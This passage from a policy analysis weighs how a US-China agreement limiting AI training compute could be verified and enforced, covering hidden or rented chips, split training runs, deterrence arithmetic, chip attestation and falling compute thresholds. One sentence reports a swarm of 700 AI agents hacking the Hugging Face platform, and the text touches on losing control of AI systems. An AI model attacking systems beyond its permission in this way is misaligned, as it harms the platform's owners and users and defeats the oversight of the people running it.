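| What the chips compute | Almost nothing without records or access | A fermenter |
| Research methods and copied weights | Almost nothing | What a weapons scientist knows |

A large data centre is about as hard to hide as the radar was, but finding one proves much less. A photograph was enough to prove that the radar broke the ABM Treaty, but a photograph of a data centre cannot show the computation that the reference agreement regulates.

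A missile test is closer to a training run, since both happen over a limited time and give off signals. But a missile's signals give some indication of how far it flew, while a data centre's electricity use mainly shows how busy it is. A company serving millions of customers may keep its chips as busy as one training a new model.

The fermenter is therefore the most troubling comparison. A data centre, like the plant at Stepnogorsk, looks the same from above whatever it is used for. Chips can also switch from permitted to forbidden work within hours and leave no residue, while the Soviet program left signs that visiting experts recognised. But a compute threshold has one advantage for the enforcer, because a reliable record could show whether it had been exceeded, whereas whether work violated the BWC depended on its purpose.

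### Hidden chips, rented chips and divided runs

The simplest way to cheat would be to record a training run in a declared data centre as ordinary customer service. Good records would make this difficult, but a government could avoid the records altogether by using chips that the inventory left out.

Any inventory would begin with each country declaring what it already owned, and false first declarations caused much of the trouble in Iraq and North Korea. Governments also don't know where many chips have gone. The research group CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. This smuggling broke American export rules, not a treaty, but the wide range shows how poor the records are. American sales records will also become less useful as China makes more of its own chips. Bessent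 said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they were allowed to buy, because China was trying to build its own supply.

A government could instead rent chips in another country through a private company. American officials already worry about this for other reasons. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, AsiaOne reported. A cloud provider's bills and usage records are easier to show to others than intelligence is. But the customer may be a front company, and the host country may have no duty to cooperate with a treaty it never joined. Daley accepts that a working system would need help from the other states that host chips.

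Dividing a training run among several companies or sites could evade the threshold, because each part could look too small to declare. The secretariat would need a rule for adding the parts together and evidence that they belonged to one project. Chips in different places exchange data more slowly, but a government that badly wants secrecy may accept this. Developers are also learning to train equally capable models with less compute, which would let them stay under the threshold without violating the agreement.

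### How large could a secret project be?

The size of a hidden project depends on the threshold and on how long the government is willing to wait. If *C* is the compute of the run, *r* the number of operations a chip can perform per second, *u* the share of that speed it achieves in practice and *t* the length of the run in seconds, the number of chips needed is

*N* = *C* / (*r* × *u* × *t*)

The H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under an American licence in November 2026. It can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. Suppose each chip achieves 40 percent of that speed and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment.

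| Threshold, in operations | Length of run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 3 months | About 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 1 year | About 8,000 | 11 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 3 months | About 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

The first project would use as much electricity as about 37,000 American homes. An intelligence agency would have a fair chance of noticing a new site of that size, but many factories use as much power, and American analysts were slow to notice even the Krasnoyarsk radar. The second project could fit inside an existing industrial site. The third would use about as much power as a large supermarket, and satellites would be little help in finding it.

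The enrichment plant that North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker is a warning about the middle case because it was at Yongbyon, a site American satellites had monitored for decades.

People working on a secret AI project might still expose it. It would be harder to hide from them what they were making than it was at Biopreparat, although engineers might not know whether their government had declared the training run. The project would also employ far fewer people than the Soviet program did, so there would be fewer possible defectors.

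### Access that proves compliance also reveals secrets

An inspector with full access to every data centre could settle most of these doubts, but neither government is likely to allow it. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare partly because a state must reveal enough to show that it is complying, and the same information may help a rival attack or outcompete it. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, they will not reach an agreement even when both want one.

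Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the problem is worse when outsiders can't easily distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is deeply built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Missile silos are easy to recognise and stand apart from civilian industry, so satellites can count them without exposing much else. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who gets close enough to find out may also learn a company's trade secrets.

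Daley places AI chips between the two. A big cluster is a visible industrial installation, but one cluster may serve businesses, scientists, spies and soldiers. An inspector checking the size of a training run might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The answers could also reveal how quickly a country can expand its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. The CIA penetrated the inspections in Iraq, so neither government could dismiss this risk as theoretical.

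### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that better sensors and software may hinder verification, even though they could let inspectors learn what they need from less information. Software that finds a forbidden run in a set of records can also reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments or the reliability of a country's chips, especially when the records are combined with satellite images and hiring data. A government must also consider what a rival could extract from the same records years later with stronger AI.

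Suppose an inspector needs six units of information to be confident, and the inspected country will give at most four. If better software reduces the inspector's need to three, a deal becomes possible. But if the inspected country realises that each unit now reveals more and so will give only two, the sides are no closer to a deal.

Domestic politics can widen the gap. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number depended partly on seismology and partly on how much doubt the government would accept. In her history of nuclear verification, Nancy Gallagher describes how opponents of a test ban argued that a cheater could muffle an explosion in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but they assumed the conditions most favourable to a cheater. Daley expects opponents of an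 AI agreement to treat every imaginable evasion the same way and demand more intrusive checks, which would make the other government more afraid of spying.

The argument shows that better monitoring can backfire, but not that it usually will. The result depends on whether technology reduces the access inspectors need faster than it reduces the access governments will tolerate. Engineers may also be able to raise the level governments will tolerate by designing checks that disclose little.

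The most promising method is hardware attestation. A chip would use a secret cryptographic key to sign a statement about the work it had done, and the secretariat could verify the signature without seeing the model or the data. Yonadav Shavit proposed a related system in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally store snapshots of the weights they were working on, and the developer would keep enough records to prove how it had trained the model. Inspectors would check that the snapshots on a sample of chips matched the records. Shavit also wanted governments to track the supply of chips, because a country with enough untracked ones could evade the system.

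Daley welcomes such methods but doubts that they are ready for use between hostile states. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but protecting a whole country's data centres against a foreign intelligence service is much harder. Attestation also can't stop that service from combining a harmless-looking statement with what it already knows. These are good reasons for caution about relying on attestation soon, though it would only have to reduce leakage to a level both governments could accept.

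### Evidence that an enforcer can show

A signed record from a chip would have a great advantage over the American flight data on the 9M729, because both governments could examine it and show allies the result without revealing how a spy satellite works. If the secretariat found a false record at a declared site, the violator could dispute what the evidence meant but could not easily claim it was fabricated.

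Evidence about an undeclared site would be much harder to share. It would probably come from a defector, an intercepted message or a hacked computer network, and publishing it could expose the source or teach the violator how to hide the next project. The secretariat would therefore have its best evidence about declared sites, where a careful cheater is least likely to work. Its power to request a visit to a suspected site could help, but the government could refuse or delay, and it could wipe records or reassign the chips far faster than Iraq could move paper files.

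The enforcer could still publish details the violator already knew, as the United States eventually did with the 9M729's name. If it published the location of a suspected site, journalists and commercial satellites might show that the site was a data centre, but they could not show what its chips had computed. A government that refused a visit would add to the suspicion against it, but it could still say, perhaps truthfully, that it was protecting military secrets.

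### What nuclear verification suggests

In 2023 Mauricio Baker examined the record of nuclear verification to judge how well an AI treaty could be checked. Baker found that strong verification systems had no known major failures, though weaker early ones did. He is fairly optimistic that an AI treaty could be verified, provided that governments first develop secure ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and start building a system before they urgently need it.

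Before 1991, IAEA inspectors were limited to declared sites and missed Iraq's enrichment program. In 1992, the agency used more thorough tests and quickly found that North Korea's account of its plutonium was false. Russia began developing the 9M729 missile after the INF Treaty's inspections had ended, so those inspections had no chance to detect it.

"No known major failure" is also a weaker result than it sounds, because undiscovered violations cannot appear in the record. A system can fail by leaving an innocent state under suspicion as well as by missing a guilty one. UNSCOM had sweeping powers but could not confirm that Iraq had already destroyed weapons it was suspected of hiding. An inspector verifying an AI agreement might likewise find 5,000 chips missing from an inventory and be unable to tell whether they had been scrapped or moved to a secret data centre.

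Syria's case also suggests caution in applying the nuclear record to other technologies. OPCW inspectors noticed early on that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete, but they did not find the hidden bombs and rockets until after Assad fell. Chips are small and movable, so they are more like those munitions than like a reactor. An AI agreement would also begin with untested instruments and incomplete inventories, so the failures of the early nuclear systems are probably the better guide to its first years.

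## Would states be willing to punish a violation of an AI agreement?

If the secretariat proved that one party to the reference agreement had hidden a training run, only the other party could punish it severely. The United States and China build the most capable AI models, so they are both the most likely violators and the main enforcers. Washington and Moscow were in the same position in their disputes over the radar and the 9M729 missile. Iraq, by contrast, faced much stronger states that could embargo, bomb or invade it.

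A joint secretariat would examine the evidence, but the injured party would have to impose most of the penalty itself, as under the US-Soviet treaties. The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 have no enforcement or verification mechanisms at all, according to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

Five of the causes of earlier enforcement failures affect whether the injured party would act: unequal stakes, divided enforcers, a veto, the lack of a credible reward, and duress.

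### What a violator could gain

American commanders thought the 9M729 missile gave Russia little advantage, so an expensive response was hard to justify. Few officials in Washington or Beijing describe AI as offering little advantage. Lonergan quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan that calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China* that both governments put leadership in AI ahead of reducing its risks.

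A country would gain most from a violation if a lead in AI lasted. The country with the best models could use them to build better ones, and its rivals might never catch up. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of AI companies expect superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in every field, within three to five years if models keep improving as they grow, but that other researchers are more sceptical. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the winner-takes-all view, which it says is common among American policymakers.

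In the deterrence condition, *G* is the gain the violator expects, so a mistaken belief in a lasting lead matters as much as a correct one. Suppose a government believes a secret training run has a one in ten chance of bringing a lasting lead worth 1,000, and otherwise expects a gain of 10. *G* is then 109. A penalty of 50 could not deter this government even if detection and punishment were certain. If others detect nine in ten violations and punish three in ten of those they detect, the penalty *L* would have to exceed 400.

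AI models also earn money, unlike nuclear warheads. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares limits on AI with environmental treaties because both may require members to give up economic benefits.

The reference agreement keeps *G* lower than a ban would, because a government could lawfully train the same model by declaring it. The only benefit of training it secretly would be that the other side didn't know about it. That could still be worth a great deal if a few months' surprise permanently decided which side led.

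The stakes would probably be less unequal than in most of the earlier cases. If a lead lasted, the other party would lose about as much as the violator gained, so it would have a strong reason to respond. But the violator would also have a strong reason to endure the penalty.

### When an accident would hurt the violator too

A government that lost control of its own AI system would be among the victims. China's account of the September summit affirmed that AI "must be kept under human control". Chinese and American specialists have continued to discuss loss of control in unofficial talks, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing. The danger became less theoretical in July 2026, when a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok,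 2026). The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the American and Chinese governments to start discussing how to slow AI development.

An accident differs from a penalty because it does its harm whether or not anyone detects the violation. Let *a* be the extra chance that hiding a training run leads to a loss of control, and *H* the harm to the violator. The condition becomes

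*p* × *q* × *L* + *a* × *H* > *G*

With a penalty of 50 and the same chances of detection and punishment, the expected penalty is 13.5. If *G* is 109 and the government puts *H* at 2,000, an extra risk of 5 percent is enough to deter it.

Only the extra risk of a secret run counts, because a declared run could go wrong too. A secret project might be more dangerous because its engineers could not ask outsiders to check their work, but its leaders might trust their own precautions. The Soviet biological weapons program continued after the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, which is a discouraging precedent.

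Leaders may also fear AI for reasons other than losing control of it. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) reports that China's top spy chief has called AI a serious threat to Communist Party rule. A government worried about what its citizens might do with AI could still run a secret project of its own. The shared fear of losing control is therefore better at getting states to sign an agreement than at replacing penalties for violating it. It does give the enforcing state another reason to punish a violation, since the effects of an accident in the other country could cross borders.

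### Divided enforcers and commercial interests

France and Russia wanted to resume trade with Iraq, while the United States and Britain wanted to keep the sanctions. An agreement between two states avoids some of this disagreement. The National Institute for Public Policy found that bilateral agreements are generally easier to enforce, though only one of its cases was purely bilateral, and that was also the only success.

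Washington would still need help to impose its most painful penalty, cutting off advanced chips and the machines that make them. American control of the supply chain depends on the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, according to the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs. Companies in those places would lose sales, and their governments might want evidence that Washington preferred to keep secret. China also has penalties of its own. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics.

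Business interests also divide opinion within the United States. In 2023 Marco Rubio, then a senator, accused the heads of Intel, Nvidia and Qualcomm of "putting profits ahead of national security" by lobbying against export controls, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and later licensed sales of the more powerful H200. Transformer's *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again* cites a report that the Commerce Department froze some export restrictions to please Beijing. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* describes the policy as auctioning access to the highest bidder.

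American chip companies can lobby the government that enforces the controls, whereas France and Russia had to persuade other governments to relax the sanctions on Iraq. But other American companies want the controls tightened. In July 2026 Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, called for stricter ones (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Washington also does not always give way when it wants something from Beijing. The Commerce Department, for example, issued its new rules on overseas data centres three days before the Shenzhen summit.

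*The Window Before the Workarounds* (China Focus, 2026), a student prize essay, argues that limits on AI could hold where tariffs failed because only about two dozen laboratories work at the frontier, most of them with ties to the state. A small number of laboratories is easier to monitor but not necessarily easier to punish, since each one matters more to its government.

### The White House accord

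Each government would have to police its own companies before it could credibly accuse the other. On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team test that monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

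The accord is voluntary and carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. According to its text, laws might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the signatories and officials already disagree about how much the accord accomplished. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

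The reference agreement would require much more, because its rules would bind companies by law. If an American company hid a run, the US government would have to punish a business it relied on in the race with China. Investors would object too, since OpenAI was reportedly raising money that September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The outside audits could still help, because an auditor who found an undeclared run would have evidence that did not come from a spy agency.

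### The distillation dispute

A current dispute over distillation shows how the two governments handle an accusation, although neither has broken a treaty. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distill their own models, but American companies forbid customers to distill theirs to build competing products.

On September 8, 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. The agencies said the companies had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". Lim and Kok write that China called the charge "groundless". Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July.

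Twelve days after the accusation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and announced that an AI dialogue was under way. Trump and Xi confirmed the dialogue at their summit later that week, but the distillation charge remained unresolved. George Chen, a consultant quoted by Lim and Kok, expected the two sides to discuss such sensitive subjects later.

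It was reasonable to keep talking, because a channel for reporting AI accidents is useful regardless of who is right about distillation. The same choice would do more harm under a binding agreement. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the United States long tolerated Soviet and Russian violations because it cared more about its other business with Moscow. It cites a Senate committee's finding that Henry Kissinger, a senior official in the 1970s, wanted to avoid any written judgment that the Soviet Union had violated the SALT agreements. A US president who wanted a trade deal with Beijing would have a similar reason to stay silent about a violation of an AI agreement.

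The wording of the charge also raises the question of who is responsible, since a government may be aware of what a company does without having ordered it. The reference agreement would have to specify whether a state violates it by failing to stop a company. Otherwise, Beijing and Washington could both deny responsibility for the companies they depend on.

### A violator with a veto

Russia used its veto to protect Syria, and the Soviet Union could have blocked any investigation of its biological weapons. China and the United States also have vetoes, so either could block Security Council sanctions against itself. The veto would matter little in a two-party agreement, as the Krasnoyarsk case showed.

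Both parties would govern the secretariat, so the accused could still veto its findings if they required the consent of both. The injured party could act on its own judgment, but without a finding it would have more trouble persuading the allies whose chip companies it needed.

Bringing in more countries and deciding by majority vote would remove the veto, but the leading states might refuse to join. Tefera and colleagues describe how governments frustrated by a consensus rule negotiated a ban on cluster munitions separately, in the Oslo Process, which allowed voting. 111 states signed the resulting convention, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar AI treaty could put pressure on the two leaders, but it could not bind them unless they joined.

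### What compliance would earn

Saddam Hussein had little reason to finish disarming once American officials said they would keep the sanctions even if he did. The reference agreement has a built-in reward that Iraq lacked, because each party receives the other's declarations in return for its own. If one party stops providing them, the other can stop too, and neither has to wait for a power station to be built or for a vote on sanctions relief.

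Chinese officials may doubt that Washington wants such an exchange. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays the view of Chinese experts that Americans who want to slow AI and Americans who want to speed it up both aim to contain China. State media have an interest in saying so, but American statements give this view some support. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" to the world.

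Export controls are the most likely test of American intentions. Before the Beijing summit of May 2026, McGuire wrote in a second article, *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, that Chinese leaders and companies consider the controls the biggest constraint on their AI development. He wants to keep the controls out of any safety talks, and recalls that China sent diplomats who complained about them to the only such dialogue under Biden, in 2024.

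It makes sense for the United States not to ease its chip controls merely because China agrees to talk. But if complying with an agreement could never lead to easing, the controls would give China no reason to comply, and the United States could not threaten penalties it was already imposing. It had the same difficulty with Russia over the 9M729 missile. Easing the controls is also risky, because the United States cannot take back chips that China has already received.

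### Negotiating from a lead

McGuire thinks Washington should widen its AI lead over China before it negotiates. He put the lead at eight months in the spring of 2026 and argued that closing loopholes in export controls could stretch it to 18 or 24. China makes few advanced chips (2 percent of American firms' AI computing power in 2026, by his figure), so it depends heavily on foreign ones. He expects that once Beijing concluded it could not catch up, it would accept limits and keep to them for fear that superior American AI would expose any cheating.

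He argues from history that rivals have limited strategic weapons only when they were roughly equal or when one had decided it could not win. The INF Treaty is his main example of a deal signed from weakness. The Soviet Union gave up 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, after Gorbachev concluded that his country could not afford the arms race.

The National Institute for Public Policy found that governments are more likely to violate agreements they were forced to accept. The Hoover Institution recounts that Sparta made Athens cut its navy to 12 ships after defeating it in 404 BC. Nine years later, Athens had joined Sparta's enemies and was rebuilding its fleet and walls. But the Hoover Institution adds that states also cheated on treaties they had negotiated as equals, such as the London naval treaties of the 1930s.

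McGuire's own example still supports the institute's warning. The Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty voluntarily, but it did so while it was weak, and Russia secretly began developing the 9M729 missile about twenty years later, when it was recovering. Lippert (2025) observes in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* that a defeated state may not stay satisfied with an agreement as its relative power grows. Twenty years of compliance would be a great success for an AI agreement, but the balance of power in AI could shift much sooner.

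Lippert also found that 22 of 29 European agreements on conventional forces preserved the existing military balance. Stronger states usually kept their advantage and weaker ones usually accepted it, which supports McGuire's view that a leader won't bargain away its lead. China may be less willing to accept a disadvantage. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that it will refuse any deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose threatening to restrict trade to win a mutual agreement. This pressure could get China to negotiate, but it wouldn't correct unequal terms, which China would later want to escape.

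The pressure could also backfire before any agreement existed. *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) argues that tighter controls make Chinese companies more dependent on their government and so more willing to follow its priorities. *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (Singer, 2026) criticises both the demand for a full treaty and the belief that talks can succeed only when China is desperate. Narrower agreements would give each side less to gain by cheating, though they would also restrain each side less.

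A two-year American lead would make deterrence more one-sided. It might keep China from cheating, since a single secret training run would do little to close such a wide gap. But China would have less power to detect or punish an American violation, and Chinese leaders would know this when deciding whether to sign.

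## Would a response to an AI violation come in time?

Delayed enforcement fails when the violator gains something lasting before being penalized. In four of the earlier disputes, the enforcement lag ranged from about three years to more than sixteen, whereas a large training run takes a few months.

### How long the earlier responses took

| Violation | Began | Found or charged | First costly response | Outcome |
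|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 1975, when the BWC took effect | 1989, through the main defector | None before the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 | Military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | 1981 or 1982 | 1983 | 1988, when Washington withheld START | Moscow gave up the radar in 1989 |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | 2008, with the first tests | 2014, in a public charge | 2017, with economic measures | Russia had already deployed it; the United States left the treaty in 2019 |
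| North Korea's plutonium | 2002, when the freeze collapsed | At once | 2005, when a bank froze its funds | First nuclear test in 2006 |

Enforcement worked at Krasnoyarsk partly because such a radar took five to seven years to build, so even a slow response could come before it was finished. Russia took about eight years to test and deploy its missile, and the first economic measures came a year after that. North Korea lost access to its money a year before its first nuclear test and went ahead anyway, so an early penalty has to be strong as well.

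Governments can move faster. The agreement to remove Syria's chemical weapons came 24 days after the sarin attack on Ghouta. But Obama had warned Syria against using chemical weapons a year earlier, and the world could see that the attack had killed hundreds of people. A secret training run would probably not create the same urgency.

### How fast AI moves

Under the assumptions used earlier for the reference agreement, about 32,000 H200 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in three months. The United States first approached Russia about the 9M729 a year and a half after briefing Congress on it, and those chips could complete six such runs in a row in that time.

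Suppose detecting a hidden run, making a finding, deciding to act and imposing a penalty took three months each. That would be very quick by arms control standards, yet the penalty would come nine months after the model was finished. Daley writes that a system provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a run only after the violator has trained and copied the model.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, studied this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively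 attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

By contrast, Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company, although AI was automating some parts of the research. A month later the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements can be true if AI helped the company release models more often without raising the overall rate of improvement much. Anthropic and Google DeepMind may also be progressing at different speeds.

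Some forecasters expect much more acceleration. Before METR's report, the most bullish member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave even odds that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A response that lags by several years would be too late even at the pace that Google DeepMind reported.

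METR's study also shows how long it can take outsiders to establish what a developer is doing. The study took 11 weeks, nearly as long as the three-month run, even with Anthropic cooperating. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A foreign government without such access would know even less. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. The acceleration became clear only with data from models Anthropic had not released.

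### The falling compute calculation

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If a capability needs *C*₀ operations today, and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it needs

*C*ₜ = *C*₀ / *r*ᵗ

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and benchmarks on a single scale and uses it to estimate that training was becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, one thirty-sixth as many. An agreement that required states to declare training runs above 10²⁶ operations would stop covering that capability long before a dispute as slow as the one over the 9M729 missile ended.

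The result depends heavily on the rate, and Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured a much slower one. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, they found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, fell 44-fold over seven years. That is a factor of about 1.7 a year, or a halving about every 16 months.

Efficiency could also be improving more than sixfold a year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that capability depends on both efficiency and the amount of compute. If better software alone has doubled the pace of progress, efficiency must be improving more than twice as fast as before, and she suggests two to three times as fast. At double the speed, a sixfold yearly improvement becomes 36-fold, because two years' gains happen in one.

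| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after two years | H200 chips for a three-month run by then | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | About 11,000 | 4 years 5 months |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | About 900 | 15 months |
| 36-fold | 7.7 × 10²² | About 25 | 8 months |

The last row is an extrapolation that nobody should rely on. It assumes that the acceleration METR measured at one company spreads to the whole industry and lasts for two years, but Cotra notes that each new improvement takes more work to find than the one before. The middle row is more plausible, but it also assumes that the rate is steady and that an average across many benchmarks holds for whichever capability the agreement is meant to catch. The violator must also know the new methods, and it may not if a rival discovered them and kept them secret.

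Even the slowest rate would cause trouble in a dispute as long as the six-year one over Krasnoyarsk, because the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 20. Cheaper hardware would lower the cost of training further. An older CNAS projection, which counts both hardware and software, has the cost of training a model of a given capability falling about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year.

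### Compute as a guide to capability

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations might already be too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4, 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less compute than that. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, was discussing how developers might pace their own work, but a treaty with that threshold would have let Anthropic train most of its 2026 models without declaring them.

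The disclosure immediately worried people who had been counting on compute limits. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called it "really bad news" for proposed agreements based on monitoring compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He guessed that Anthropic's strongest released models had used more than 10²⁶ operations, and that matching the first of them with newer methods would still take about that much. If he is right, the threshold would cover such a model for now, but any further improvement in methods could bring it below the threshold.

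Changes in how developers train models have also weakened the link between compute and capability. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. When the European Union drafted its AI law, this stage accounted for 90 to 99 percent of the compute used in training, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now get much of a model's ability from later training, text written by other models, and distillation, and regulators often leave the compute for these out of their totals.

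OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. It would track efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. Kaplan sees both advantages and drawbacks in it. The measure does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Checking it would also require access to the model, whereas inspectors can at least count chips.

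A lower threshold would help for a time. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommended that regulators update their thresholds and combine them with other measures. A national regulator can do that on its own, but the United States and China would have to agree on each change. The INF Treaty's joint commission once went sixteen years without meeting.

### What enforcement could take back

Satellites could confirm that Russia had pulled down the Krasnoyarsk radar, but they could not show whether a government ordered to delete an AI model had kept a copy. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Deleting a model also leaves no wreckage to inspect, and Iraq could not prove that it had destroyed its missiles even though their remains were in the desert.

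Even if every copy of the hidden model were deleted, the violator's engineers would still know which methods had worked and could use them in the next declared run. They might also have distilled the model into a smaller one that stayed under the threshold. North Korea's weapons engineers would need plutonium or enriched uranium to use their knowledge again, but an AI developer would need only chips, which it could lawfully own.

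The gain could also grow during the dispute. Suppose a hidden model lets the violator do research 50% faster than its rival, and the two governments argue about it for two years. By then the violator would be ahead by a year of the rival's research, and it would keep that lead even if it agreed to delete the model.

The deterrence condition can include this. Let *k* be the share of its gain that the violator keeps after enforcement. The violator still loses *L* if others detect and punish it, but it also loses the rest of the gain, so the condition becomes

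*p* × *q* × [*L* + (1 − *k*) × *G*] > *G*

In the earlier example, where *G* was 109, the violator kept its whole gain (*k* = 1), so the penalty had to exceed 400. If enforcement takes back all of the gain (*k* = 0), a penalty of about 295 is enough. The difference matters most when enforcement is reliable. If detection and punishment are certain, even a tiny extra penalty deters a violator that would lose its whole gain, but one that would keep it will cheat unless the penalty exceeds 109.

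Some gains from a hidden training run would fade even without enforcement. As the compute needed to train a given model falls, the injured party benefits as well as the cheater. It could declare a run of its own and perhaps match the hidden model within months. This would be what Iklé calls a restorative measure. It would be enough if leads in AI are short-lived, but it would come too late if they compound.

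### Copied models still need chips

Model weights do nothing until somebody runs them, and running many copies takes a lot of chips. An operator can switch off a data centre much faster than a demolition crew can remove a radar. So an enforcer that cannot recover the weights might still deny the violator much of their use.

Compute still matters after training ends. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the limit on how much compute AI agents could use on a task changed how difficult a task they could solve. A violator short of chips would have to run fewer copies or give each one less compute. That could be a serious handicap for research, where thousands of agents may work at once. It would matter less for a job that a few copies could do, such as looking for weaknesses in a rival's software.

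The violator usually controls the hardware that would have to be shut down. The United States could not turn off a data centre in Inner Mongolia without China's consent, except by sabotage or attack. It could quickly cut off Chinese customers who rent American-controlled chips abroad, and it could stop selling new chips to China, but the chips already there would keep running.

Stopping chip sales would hurt more over time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate for agents accounts for memory and communication between chips, so a country stuck with older chips would probably fall behind faster than raw computing capacity suggests. The penalty would be much heavier for China than for the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger,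 in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Shutting down a model comes closest to undoing the violation if the weights have never left the data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre that inspectors watch closely. That could work at a declared site, once engineers have built security that a government cannot defeat in its own country. At a secret site, the violator could copy the weights before inspectors knew the site existed.

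## Writing enforcement terms that answer these failures

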